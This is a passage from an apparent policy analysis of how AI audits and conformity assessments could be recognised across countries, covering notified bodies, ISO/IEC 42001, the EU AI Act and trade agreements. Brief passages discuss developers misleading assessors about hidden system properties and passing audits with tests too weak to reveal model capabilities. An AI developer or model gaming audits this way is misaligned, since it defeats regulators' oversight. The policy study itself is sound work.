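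The EU court agreed with part of this defence. A notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or go through business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the necessary steps. The court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but said national law determines when patients can claim compensation from them.

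Before the EU judgment, German courts had rejected every claim against TÜV over the implants, while a French commercial court had held it liable, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The French court awarded each claimant €3,000 in 2013. An appeal court overturned the award in 2015, and the Cour de cassation annulled the appeal ruling in 2018, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. In the meantime, the claimants had to pay the money back, the Jersey Evening Post reported.

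In a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV liable. It ordered the company to pay more than 13,000 women €3,000 each, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Two years later, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties but quashed the compensation. The appeal judges had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon, 13 years after the fraud was discovered.

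The EU also tightened its law in 2017, when it adopted a medical-device regulation that requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so it would have spanned at least one such visit. The old directive already barred manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. The regulation keeps that ban and also requires manufacturers to disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications, but they still choose and pay their notified bodies.

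The PIP case is better evidence for surprise visits and physical tests than for changing who pays the certifier. A randomly assigned certifier that announced its visits and never compared gel with implants would probably have missed the fraud too, and these rulings do not show that TÜV overlooked it to keep a client.

### Which remedy for which harm?

| Remedy | Harm it addresses | What it does not fix |
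| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | Clients seek out the most lenient body | The lenient body still gets its share of the work |
| Fixed fees from a common pool | Assessors go easy on clients to keep them, or cut prices by testing less | An assessor can take the fee and do little |
| Repeat tests by someone else | Assessors invent results or work carelessly | Both teams may use a method that misses the defect |
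| Unannounced visits | Clients hide problems before the assessor arrives | Some records are false all year round |
| Shared records of refusals | Clients keep trying until one body passes them | A lenient body may pass the client at the first attempt |
| Liability | Victims bear the cost of the assessor's mistakes | Court cases take years, and some victims never learn of the harm |
| Peer evaluation | National accreditation bodies tolerate weak assessors | Evaluators see only a small sample of the work |

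Several of these remedies depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees alone would achieve little, because without checks an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Repeat tests would give auditors only weak incentives if clients still chose them, since a reputation for leniency would still bring them work. Random assignment needs a fee that covers the cost of a proper audit.

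Repeat tests can also identify the lenient body, which random assignment leaves in operation. Suppose each of the ten bodies assesses 50 defective systems a year. The lenient body wrongly passes 20 of them, and a careful one passes two or three. If regulators retest a fifth of all systems that pass, and the retest always reveals the defect, they will find about four wrong passes a year at the lenient body and about one every two years at each careful one. They could then suspend the lenient body on evidence from its own work. Peer evaluators mainly examine the accreditation body above it, so they would be much less likely to notice the pattern.

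Retesting may not cost much compared with the harm it prevents. Duflo and colleagues estimate the gross cost of their reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

A shared record of refusals would be cheaper still. It should include withdrawn applications, because otherwise a client that expects to fail could stay off the record by withdrawing the day before the decision. It should also give the reasons for each refusal and let the company show what it has since changed. Otherwise, other bodies might copy a mistaken refusal instead of examining the product, which could shut a sound product out of every country in the arrangement.

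Country B could do some of this without its partners' consent. Its regulator could keep recognising foreign assessors but draw one at random for each product, collect a fixed fee from the company and pay the assessor itself. The CV company would still need only one assessment for B, and could still have it done abroad. But it could no longer choose the assessor, so it couldn't simply reuse the certificate it already has from A.

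### What independence would mean for an AI audit

Cihon and colleagues recommend that qualified, independent assessors gather their own evidence instead of relying on documents from the applicant. They also say that assessments should continue after the first certificate, and that failing should hurt applicants' reputation or sales enough to make them take the requirements seriously. But they warn that if the process is too burdensome, companies that meet the requirements might not apply.

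They want separate evidence because an applicant could otherwise mislead the assessor, especially to get a certificate it doesn't deserve. The risk is probably greatest for properties of an AI system that outsiders can't see. Cihon and colleagues call these "Potemkin attributes" and give as examples the system's security and how much testing it underwent. Bias is somewhat easier to check, because an outsider can detect it by observing many decisions. The CV auditor should therefore write and run its own test CVs. It should also ask for the raw logs of the company's internal tests, since a summary could leave out the bad runs. An auditor that does this could still depend on the CV company for its income, so these steps complement the changes to assignment and pay but don't replace them.

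Surprise checks could be easier for software than for implants. An auditor can open an ordinary customer account and submit test CVs without telling the company, so the company can't prepare a special version for the test. This works only for a product already on sale. For an unreleased model, the developer has to grant access, and it could offer better access to evaluators who have been lenient in the past. Random assignment would then achieve little unless the developer also had to give every assigned evaluator the same access.

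Choosing assessors at random also requires several competent bodies. If only two organisations can test a model for a particular danger, both will know the few developers well and expect to work with them again. Paying the assessors from a common pool would still help, but regulators would have to rely more on repeat tests by their own staff.

Independent assessors can also lack a method that works. *Do Codes of Conduct Improve Worker Rights in Supply Chains?* reports that even rigorous factory audits, overseen by several kinds of stakeholder, failed to identify discrimination and violations of freedom of association. The auditor of a CV-ranking system has an advantage over a factory inspector checking a foreman for discrimination, because the auditor can change the name on a CV from a man's to a woman's and see whether the ranking changes.

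## Which AI certificates already count abroad?

The CV company can already buy one kind of AI certificate that accreditation bodies in several countries recognise. It certifies conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to manage its AI. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products, according to Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), so employers who buy the CV software could seek certification too. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in March 2026, but that does not oblige anyone to get certified.

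To prepare, the CV company would write an AI policy, assess the risks its software poses to applicants, and choose controls to deal with them. An annex to the standard lists possible controls, for example on data quality. The company writes a statement of applicability, listing the controls it applies and its reasons for leaving others out. It then has to check whether the controls work. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a minimum shortlisting ratio, so the company sets its own objective and might choose 0.80 because the law in country A requires it.

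### From the certifier's accreditation to the buyer

A's accreditation body first has to assess the auditor against both the general standard for certifiers of management systems and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025 to add requirements specific to AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, includes many of the ISO/IEC 42006 clauses in its checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

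Each person on the audit team needs university-level education or training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of training and some experience of auditing other management systems. Together, the team must know about bias, data quality, software development and the law on AI. The team must also be able to trace serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

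One year of AI work is not much for someone judging controls on a complicated system, although colleagues can supply some of the technical knowledge. Until the end of 2027, experience from three information-security audits, instead of three AI audits, can also qualify someone to lead a team. This was probably unavoidable, since few people had audited against a standard less than two years old.

The certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It must also have insurance or similar cover for failures in its certification work, in proportion to its clients' turnover. The cover excludes product liability, so it is not meant to compensate an applicant whom a client's software wrongly ranks low.

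The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the CV company's documents to understand how it has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they check whether the system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of records. They would probably ask for the company's bias test results, but the clauses NABCB reproduces do not require them to run their own tests. If the company aims for a ratio of 0.80 and its records show 0.85, it has met its objective. If it never measured the ratio, the auditors should record a fault.

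The company can tell the certifier before the audit that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company grants access. A buyer may not learn that material was withheld, because the certificate doesn't have to mention what the auditors did not see.

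The company must correct any major faults before the certifier issues the certificate, but for minor ones the certifier only has to accept a plan to correct them. Yearly surveillance audits follow. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a certificate for four AI services in November 2024 and says it passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. One of the services, Amazon Bedrock, lets customers use models from several developers. The certificate covers how Amazon manages the service, not the models themselves. It also predates ISO/IEC 42006, so no accreditation body could have assessed Amazon's certifier against the published standard when the certificate was issued.

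The CV company's certificate shows an employer in country B which activities and sites it covers and which version of the statement of applicability it is based on. The employer should ask for that statement, because the certificate does not show which controls the company left out. The employer can also use CertSearch, a database of accredited management-system certificates, to check whether the certificate is genuine. IAF kept the database, and its members agreed in principle to transfer it to Global ACI, according to IAF's *GA Resolutions* (2025).

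After these checks, the employer has evidence that the CV company had a management system that met ISO/IEC 42001 and that it followed its own rules in the sample the auditors saw. The certificate is not evidence that the software is accurate, fair or secure, or that the model inside it is safe. It also does not establish that the software is legal. According to a note in the general standard for certifiers, such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

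### Does the worldwide arrangement cover it?

The worldwide recognition arrangement had no specific entry for ISO/IEC 42001 when Global ACI took it over in January 2026. IAF's *Annex 1*, which lists what the arrangement covered at the end of 2024, includes standards for quality, information security, energy, bribery and other subjects, but not AI. The later list on IAF's archived website does not include AI either. IAF's members recommended that Global ACI recognise all schemes on IAF's list at the end of 2025, which would keep the existing entries but not add one for AI (IAF, 2025). Global ACI can add subjects itself, so a buyer would need to check its current list.

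The arrangement still partly covers the certificate despite the missing entry. IAF separated a main scope, which covers a whole type of certification, from a sub-scope, which covers one standard. Within the main scope, certificates are "equally reliable" because all the certifiers meet the same general standard. Within a sub-scope, they are also "equivalent" because the certified organisations meet the same standard too. An accreditation body that has signed only for management systems in general has shown its peers that it can judge whether a certifier runs audits properly, but not necessarily whether the certifier understands AI.

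Adding a sub-scope takes time. In 2021, ISO published its compliance management standard, ISO 37301, and requirements for the certifiers, and IAF's list included both by the end of 2024. If AI management took equally long after the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, IAF would add it around 2028.

The Asia-Pacific region has moved faster. APAC's regional arrangement already covers AI management systems, and its signatories must promote the acceptance of one another's accredited certificates among users in their economies. Singapore launched its accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2025 (Singapore Accreditation Council, *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). A Singaporean certificate may therefore have firmer backing in Japan than in France, if the accreditation bodies in Singapore and Japan have both signed the arrangement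 for AI management systems.

The British Standards Institution (BSI), a certifier unrelated to the German cybersecurity agency with the same initials, obtained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the Dutch, British and American accreditation bodies. It presents this as a world first (BSI, 2026). Seeking all three suggests that one accreditation may not be enough for customers everywhere. But a certifier may also collect accreditations for marketing, or because its local offices already work with those bodies.

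The gap could matter in a contract. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) offers its model clause for procurement documents as well as regulations. The clause requires accreditation "for the relevant standard and scope". If that phrase refers to the certifier's accreditation, the CV company's certificate qualifies. If it refers to what the accreditation body has signed for, a competitor could argue that the certificate doesn't qualify. A purchasing department can avoid this dispute by naming ISO/IEC 42001 and the accreditation bodies it trusts.

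It is hard to tell how many buyers have faced the question. The ISO Survey regularly counts certificates by standard, but its 2024 results, as reproduced in Global STD's *Infografia ISO Survey 2024* (2025), include no figure for ISO/IEC 42001. The number of these certificates has probably grown since 2024, as more certifiers have gained accreditation. The American accounting firm Aprio (2026), for instance, was accredited in April 2026.

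### Assessing products and applications

Buyers who want to know about a product need a different kind of assessment. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that the British Standards Institution launched in October 2026. The table compares them with the institution's certification of management systems.

| Service | What BSI examines | What the client receives |
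| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation's AI management system | An accredited certificate |
| Performance assessment for large language models | How well a finished application, such as a chatbot, answers questions or summarises texts | Test results, with strengths and areas for improvement |
| AI risk management assessment | How the developer identifies and controls the risks of one product | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |
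| Assessment of high-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data | For now, preparation for the assessment required by EU law |

The performance assessment comes closest to measuring what a product does. If the CV company added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, BSI could measure how often its answers were correct, relevant or abusive. It would test the chatbot with the company's data, instructions and safeguards, since these can considerably change how the underlying model behaves. An employer in B could use the results without agreeing with A on how many wrong answers are acceptable, though it would need to know which questions BSI had asked.

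The results would be accepted more readily abroad if BSI's laboratory held accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, because the worldwide arrangement already covers testing. The announcement, as Biometric Update reports it, mentions no such accreditation for these tests. An accreditation body would have to decide whether the test method is valid, which is difficult when the product being tested is a chatbot. A laboratory can check a thermometer against a more accurate one, but there may be no agreed set of correct answers for checking a test of "contextual relevance".

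Accreditation bodies have begun to accredit assessors of AI products, at least for biometrics. In March, the Dutch body accredited the German company DEKRA to assess the same types of biometric system that BSI's scheme covers. By October, neither company had announced that a government had designated it to carry out the assessments EU law requires. Companies may advertise a readiness check, a voluntary certificate and a legally required assessment in similar words, so a foreign buyer could easily confuse them.

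Singapore is trying to work out what makes a good test of an AI application before anyone issues certificates based on such tests. In February 2025, its AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which pairs organisations that use generative AI with firms that test their particular applications. The foundation wants to turn the experience into shared norms and practices. Other countries could adopt a method that worked for both a hospital and a bank, for instance, but the pilot does not oblige them to accept the results of tests done in Singapore.

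### What a crosswalk does

BSI bases its risk management assessment partly on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST, the American standards institute. A certificate can refer to that framework even if NIST has examined neither the product nor the assessor. The same caution applies to crosswalks, tables that match items in one framework to corresponding items in another.

In 2023, Singapore and NIST published a crosswalk between NIST's framework and AI Verify, the Singaporean government's testing framework and software toolkit. Under AI Verify, a company provides evidence about fairness, and under NIST's framework, it evaluates bias and documents the results, so a crosswalk can pair these two items. The CV company could then use one set of test records for both and see which NIST items it had not yet covered. This is a practical example of the interoperability that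 Ema and colleagues proposed.

But matching requirements can still set different standards. The laws of A and B would match fully in a crosswalk, since both concern whether the software shortlists enough women, but 0.85 is legal in A and illegal in B. Two items may also overlap only partly, for example if one requires a test and the other accepts a written explanation.

A crosswalk also doesn't show who did the assessment. A company can run AI Verify's tests itself, and the table gives an American buyer no reason to trust that it ran them carefully. For recognition, someone would have to check the assessors' competence, and some authority would have to promise to accept their results. With these two frameworks, there is no verdict to accept, because NIST's framework sets no pass mark and NIST does not certify companies against it.

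### Is the field ready for accreditation?

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) concluded that AI assurance was mostly not ready. It counted more than 524 companies in the British market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but found the quality of their services unclear. Some certificates for competence in AI assurance existed, but none were issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the British accreditation body. The roadmap also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm.

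To improve quality, the government considered supporting professional qualifications for individual assessors, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting their firms.

According to the roadmap, certifying a method such as a bias audit could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and a certified firm might find it harder to improve its method as better ones appeared. Certification could also be expensive. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria for security products, where certification takes six months to a year on average and many firms have opted out because of the expense. Accreditation had a more basic problem. There were few standards for accredited firms to assess anything against, and the firms' services differed so much that common requirements would be hard to write.

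The government therefore chose to start with the assessors. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and a survey of the information they need from clients. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. The roadmap described accredited management-system certification as possibly the most feasible way to improve quality among assurance firms in the near term. That certification would cover how those firms run their own services, so the remark is weaker support for certifying AI developers than it first appears.

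The consortium now exists. By June 2026, BCS, the British professional body for IT, was leading its work on the profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute worked on measurement and innovation, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* by the trade association techUK. techUK leads an industry advisory group. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 when the roadmap came out, but it had accredited BSI by November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). UKAS has since finished the pilot and now handles applications as part of its normal work, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

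One drawback of qualifying people first is that the international network of accreditation bodies recognises accredited organisations, so a buyer abroad would have to learn what a new British qualification means. Still, an accreditation body can only judge an AI auditor's competence after someone has described what a competent AI auditor knows. If other countries adopted the British description, later accreditation could be more comparable across countries.

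### Should recognition start with management systems?

Management systems are the easiest place to start because most of the institutions already exist. Aprio added ISO/IEC 42001 to an accredited programme that already covered information security and quality. The standard is the same in every country, and the certificate does not lapse whenever a company retrains its model. Better management should also make later product tests easier, because a company that doesn't know where its data came from will struggle to give a testing laboratory what it needs. In BSI's research, only a quarter of business leaders had a formal AI governance programme, and 28% knew what data sources went into training or running their AI models. BSI sells certification, so these numbers deserve some caution.

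A certificate may lead people to trust products that nobody has tested. In a FocalData survey that BSI cites, 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. Many may not ask what the organisation validated. The disclaimer on the certificate helps only those who read it, and a company's website can display the accreditation logo much more prominently than the limits of the audit. The breast-implant maker PIP held approval for its quality system throughout the years it used the wrong gel.

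A certificate could also weaken demand for tests. If one supplier offers an employer in B a certificate and another offers a costly bias test on local CVs, the purchasing department may choose the certificate because it is easier to process. The supplier that paid for the more useful evidence would then lose the contract.

This is a good reason to limit what the certificate can be used for, but a weaker reason to refuse it. The employer could accept it instead of asking who is responsible for the software and how the company handles complaints, and still insist on test results. This is harder to do for frontier models, because far fewer people can judge the tests. A developer could earn the certificate by carefully following its own procedure for testing whether a model helps attackers, even if the test was too easy to reveal what the model can do.

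## Can a foreign assessment satisfy an AI law?

If country B belongs to the EU, the CV software comes under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Before selling such a system in the EU, the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must show that it meets requirements on matters such as training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't require an outside assessor from any country for this kind of software, so it gives no formal status to the report the CV company already has from its auditor in country A.

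### Who has to assess what

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including employment, education and access to services such as credit, providers check their own systems through "internal control", according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The CV company would review its own quality management and technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity. It could use the auditor's ratio of 0.85 as evidence, wherever the auditor is based, but it alone would be responsible for the declaration.

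In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) criticise this reliance on self-assessment. They treat it as a form of internal auditing and argue that researchers and civil society also need access to high-risk systems and their data. In their view, a conformity assessment is meant to establish compliance, while an independent audit is meant to find harm, including harm that the rules may have missed. The Commission can move any of the seven areas to a procedure with a notified body, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. If it did this for recruitment, the location of the CV company's auditor would then matter a great deal.

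The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. Here the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, European standards that give a presumption of conformity with the law. If those standards don't exist yet, or the provider has applied only part of them, it generally needs a notified body. AI that performs a safety function in a medical device, or in certain other products with their own EU safety laws, follows the procedure those laws require.

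| What needs assessing | Who assesses it | Could a body outside the EU do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruitment software and most other Annex III systems | The provider | The provider may hire any auditor to help, but remains responsible |
| Biometric systems without fully applied standards | A notified body | Only under an agreement with the EU |
| The same systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | A market surveillance authority | No |
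| AI in medical devices and similar products | Often a notified body, depending on the product law | Only under an agreement with the EU |
| Systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, if they need an outside assessment | The European Commission | No |
| General-purpose AI models | Nobody carries out a conformity assessment | There is no certificate to recognise |

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system. It can get access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it runs its own, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could not replace this work, because the certifier isn't required to test anything.

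The Act also covers software that changes after the assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A company that sells face recognition could therefore describe in advance how its system will keep learning and within what limits. This is more practical than certifying one version at a time, as the Common Criteria does, but it requires more trust from a country that accepts the certificate. That country would be relying on the assessor's judgement of a plan, and on versions that did not exist at the time of the assessment.

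### The route for foreign bodies

The European Commission's *Article 39* sets two conditions for a body outside the EU to do a notified body's work. The EU must have an agreement with the body's country, and the body must meet the requirements of Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Those requirements include independence from providers, staff who understand AI, confidentiality and liability insurance. A body that meets both conditions "may be authorised", so authorisation is not automatic.

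Here, the country accepts the assessor's competence, one of the four things it can accept, because the auditor in A would apply the AI Act rather than A's own law. Without a treaty, even flawless accreditation would not give the auditor the authority to apply the Act.

The two governments decide whether to conclude a treaty. Recital 127 of the EU AI Act links such treaties to the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade and calls on the Commission to "actively explore" international instruments, particularly mutual recognition agreements. But a recital only explains a law, so a country that wants an agreement can't use it to force the Commission to negotiate.

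A foreign certifier can avoid the problem by setting up a company in a member state and applying there. BSI has used a Dutch company as its notified body for other products since the United Kingdom left the EU. This is realistic for a large certifier but much less so for a small auditing firm in A. A notified body may also subcontract particular tasks if the provider agrees, the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, and the notified body takes full responsibility for the result. It is unclear whether a laboratory abroad could take on such tasks, because Article 31 also requires a notified body to be established under the law of a member state.

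### Later dates and too few notified bodies

The EU has had trouble getting its own assessors ready. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

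The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies partly to delays in preparing standards and setting up national conformity assessment frameworks. Designations under the Act have also been slow. Neither BSI nor DEKRA, for instance, had announced one by October.

Notified bodies under the older product laws may temporarily assess the AI in those products without yet being designated under the AI Act. A national authority must already have checked their independence and their competence in AI, and they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. A body that wants designation under both laws can make a single application where the product law provides for one.

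The stopgap applies to bodies that a member state has notified. So even if the EU accepts a Bern or Sydney laboratory's certificates by treaty under one of the older product laws, the laboratory can't assume that it may assess the AI in the same product.

Postponement gives negotiators more time, but they may not be able to use much of it. The FDA could watch European inspectors at work because those inspectors had been visiting factories for decades. A foreign government trying to show that its assessors could apply the AI Act would have few European assessments to compare their work with, and in some areas no finished standard to train them on.

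### Could an existing agreement cover AI?

Canada is the most obvious candidate for mutual recognition with the EU. On 8 December 2025, the two agreed to launch exploratory talks towards the "potential future mutual recognition" of assessments of AI-enabled products, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). They named the conformity-assessment protocol to their trade agreement, CETA, as a possible means and the AI Act's procedure as the framework. They signed a memorandum on AI the same day, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025), but the recognition of assessments is still only a subject for talks.

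The CETA protocol would suit AI fairly well because it lets accreditation bodies do much of the checking. European Accreditation's *Canada and the European Union strengthen accreditation partnership with a five-year renewal* reports that the accreditation bodies on both sides have extended their cooperation.

Reciprocity is harder. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended, so European assessors might get little Canadian work in return. A similar imbalance weakened the EU–US annex on electrical safety. The imbalance may matter less here, because the EU would also benefit if Canadian companies got used to building products to its rules.

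Switzerland has the closest ties to the EU market, but its agreement with the EU on conformity assessment has no AI chapter. The two sides signed a package on 2 March 2026 that updates the agreement and its rules for twenty product sectors, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026). Both sides still have to ratify it. Under the Council of the European Union's *Amending Protocol to the Agreement* (2026), a joint committee could add an AI chapter if both sides consented. The medical-device chapter lapsed in 2021, so Swiss assessors have reason not to assume that consent.

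Until then, a Swiss manufacturer may need two assessments for one product. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence an update* notes that the current agreement does not cover the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so the manufacturer must meet them separately even if a Swiss body has already assessed the rest of the product.

Swiss law also complicates an AI chapter. Switzerland has no overarching AI law, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. In an overview of its options, the federal government noted that following the AI Act's approach could make Swiss products easier to sell in the EU but would mean a high level of regulation at home. *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, by the law firm CMS, lists an agreement on AI assessments as a measure Switzerland could add to any of the regulatory options. Swiss assessors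 could in principle learn to apply the EU's AI rules to exports even if Switzerland regulated its domestic market more lightly. But the updated agreement generally ties recognition to EU law and corresponding Swiss provisions, so the EU might well ask for more than assessors who know its rules.

Assessments from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may come to count under the EU's AI Act without a recognition agreement. The three countries belong to the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's single-market law to them, and in June 2026 the Act was under scrutiny for inclusion, according to the Future of Life Institute. If they adopt it, their assessors can become notified bodies through the ordinary process.

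The EU's older agreements with Japan and Australia apply to listed product sectors, and the lists were written long before the AI Act, so both agreements would need amending to cover it. The 1998 EU–US agreement would also need amending. Its most successful annexes concern radio equipment and electromagnetic compatibility. Under the Omnibus, a product that needs an outside assessment only because of radio spectrum or interference, and not for health and safety, no longer meets the test that would make the AI inside it high-risk. American laboratories that test radios for the European market will therefore rarely have high-risk AI to assess.

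### Why general-purpose models fall outside

The frontier model inside the CV software is subject to different rules from the software itself. Article 3 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, with different duties. A notified body in Munich can't certify a model under the Act, so a body in A has no such certification to offer for EU recognition.

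The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, through its AI Office, and has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must evaluate them, and their evidence could include an evaluation by a foreign institute or company. The AI Office can consider that evaluation without a treaty. It can also find the evaluation inadequate, because Article 39 covers only the activities of notified bodies and so doesn't require the Office to accept it.

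The Omnibus extended the AI Office's exclusive role to more of the products built on these models. If the foreign laboratory that made a model also sold recruitment software based on it, the AI Office would normally supervise both, even if two companies in the same group had developed them. National authorities still supervise some systems, such as those in sectors that already have a specialised regulator. When a system under the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission carries it out itself. The largest AI developers may therefore have less use for Article 39 than a small company that builds a biometric product on someone else's model.

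Few countries outside the EU issue binding decisions on AI models that the EU could accept. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

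Schwab and colleagues published these results as a working draft, and the counts depend on how they separated and classified provisions. Their sample also leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

### Could one American audit serve several laws?

American states have proposed several kinds of AI audit, which would require auditors to assess different things. California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injury or property damage, so the certifier would have to judge whether the developer had taken enough care to prevent such harm. AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, where the public could report misconduct. Illinois's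 SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

The White House accord of September 2026 also involves an external auditor, but it is voluntary. A company could give the auditor's report to the authorities in Illinois or Brussels, but the accord does not oblige them to accept it.

States with their own audit laws could copy the five medical-device regulators and have one auditor cover both the questions they share and those specific to each state. A state can accept another state's audits by statute, without a treaty. It would mainly have to decide whether it trusted the other state to discipline bad auditors. Enrolling auditors, as AB 1405 proposes, would help identify them, but a register is weaker evidence of competence than an examination by an accreditation body.

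Adding the EU would be more difficult, partly because the laws define harm differently. California's frontier model law, SB 53, ties its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU's AI Act. Suppose a model helps testers break into a simulated power network in 12 of 40 attempts. An auditor could report that result in both California and the EU, but would have to judge separately what it means under each law.

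The laws may also define independence differently. Under ISO/IEC definitions, a certifier that the developer pays can be a third party. Hartmann and colleagues reserve "third-party" for auditors with no contractual relationship to the developer and class paid auditors as second parties. A law that adopted their definition would reject a paid auditor that another law accepted, even if nobody questioned the auditor's findings.

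California could not make its own agreement under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, which requires one between the EU and a country. The federal government would have to negotiate for the states, as it did for American laboratories in 1998. Even then, the agreement could cover only high-risk systems, while much of the American debate is about frontier models.

A shared audit is more attractive if developers use the same safeguards everywhere. Schwab and colleagues report disagreement about whether they will. One view is that a developer can sell an identical model in every market and prepare fuller documents only for Europe, so European rules need not spread. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and companies that sign the code would apply it worldwide because making a different version for each market would be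 expensive. If the second view is right, auditors in Illinois and evaluators working for the AI Office will often examine the same safeguards, and running the same tests twice would be wasteful.

### A shared standard from China

Countries that would not accept each other's legal verdicts can still use the same technical standard. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that officials at a press conference organised by China's market regulator announced that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI, developed under Chinese leadership. The standard is the fourth part of a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning, and it provides a process framework. The officials described it as an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European requirements.

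That description comes from the Chinese side and may be overstated. European standards bodies regularly adopt international standards, but a company that follows one is presumed to conform with the AI Act only if the EU has also published a reference to it in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the Act. Otherwise, a notified body might find the standard useful but could not treat compliance with it as proof that a system meets the law.

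A process standard is also one of the easier things for countries to share. It can require the CV company to decide what data it needs, check the data against that decision and correct what is wrong. An assessor in Shanghai and one in Hamburg could examine the same records and agree that the company had done this. They could agree even if most of the CVs came from men, as long as the company had set no requirement for the balance of men and women.

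China's rules show how much legal judgements of the same test result can differ between countries. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities. If a Chinese laboratory accurately measured how often a chatbot refuses to discuss a banned political subject, a European regulator could accept the measurement but regard a high refusal rate as a defect.

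### Can a foreign assessor judge fundamental rights?

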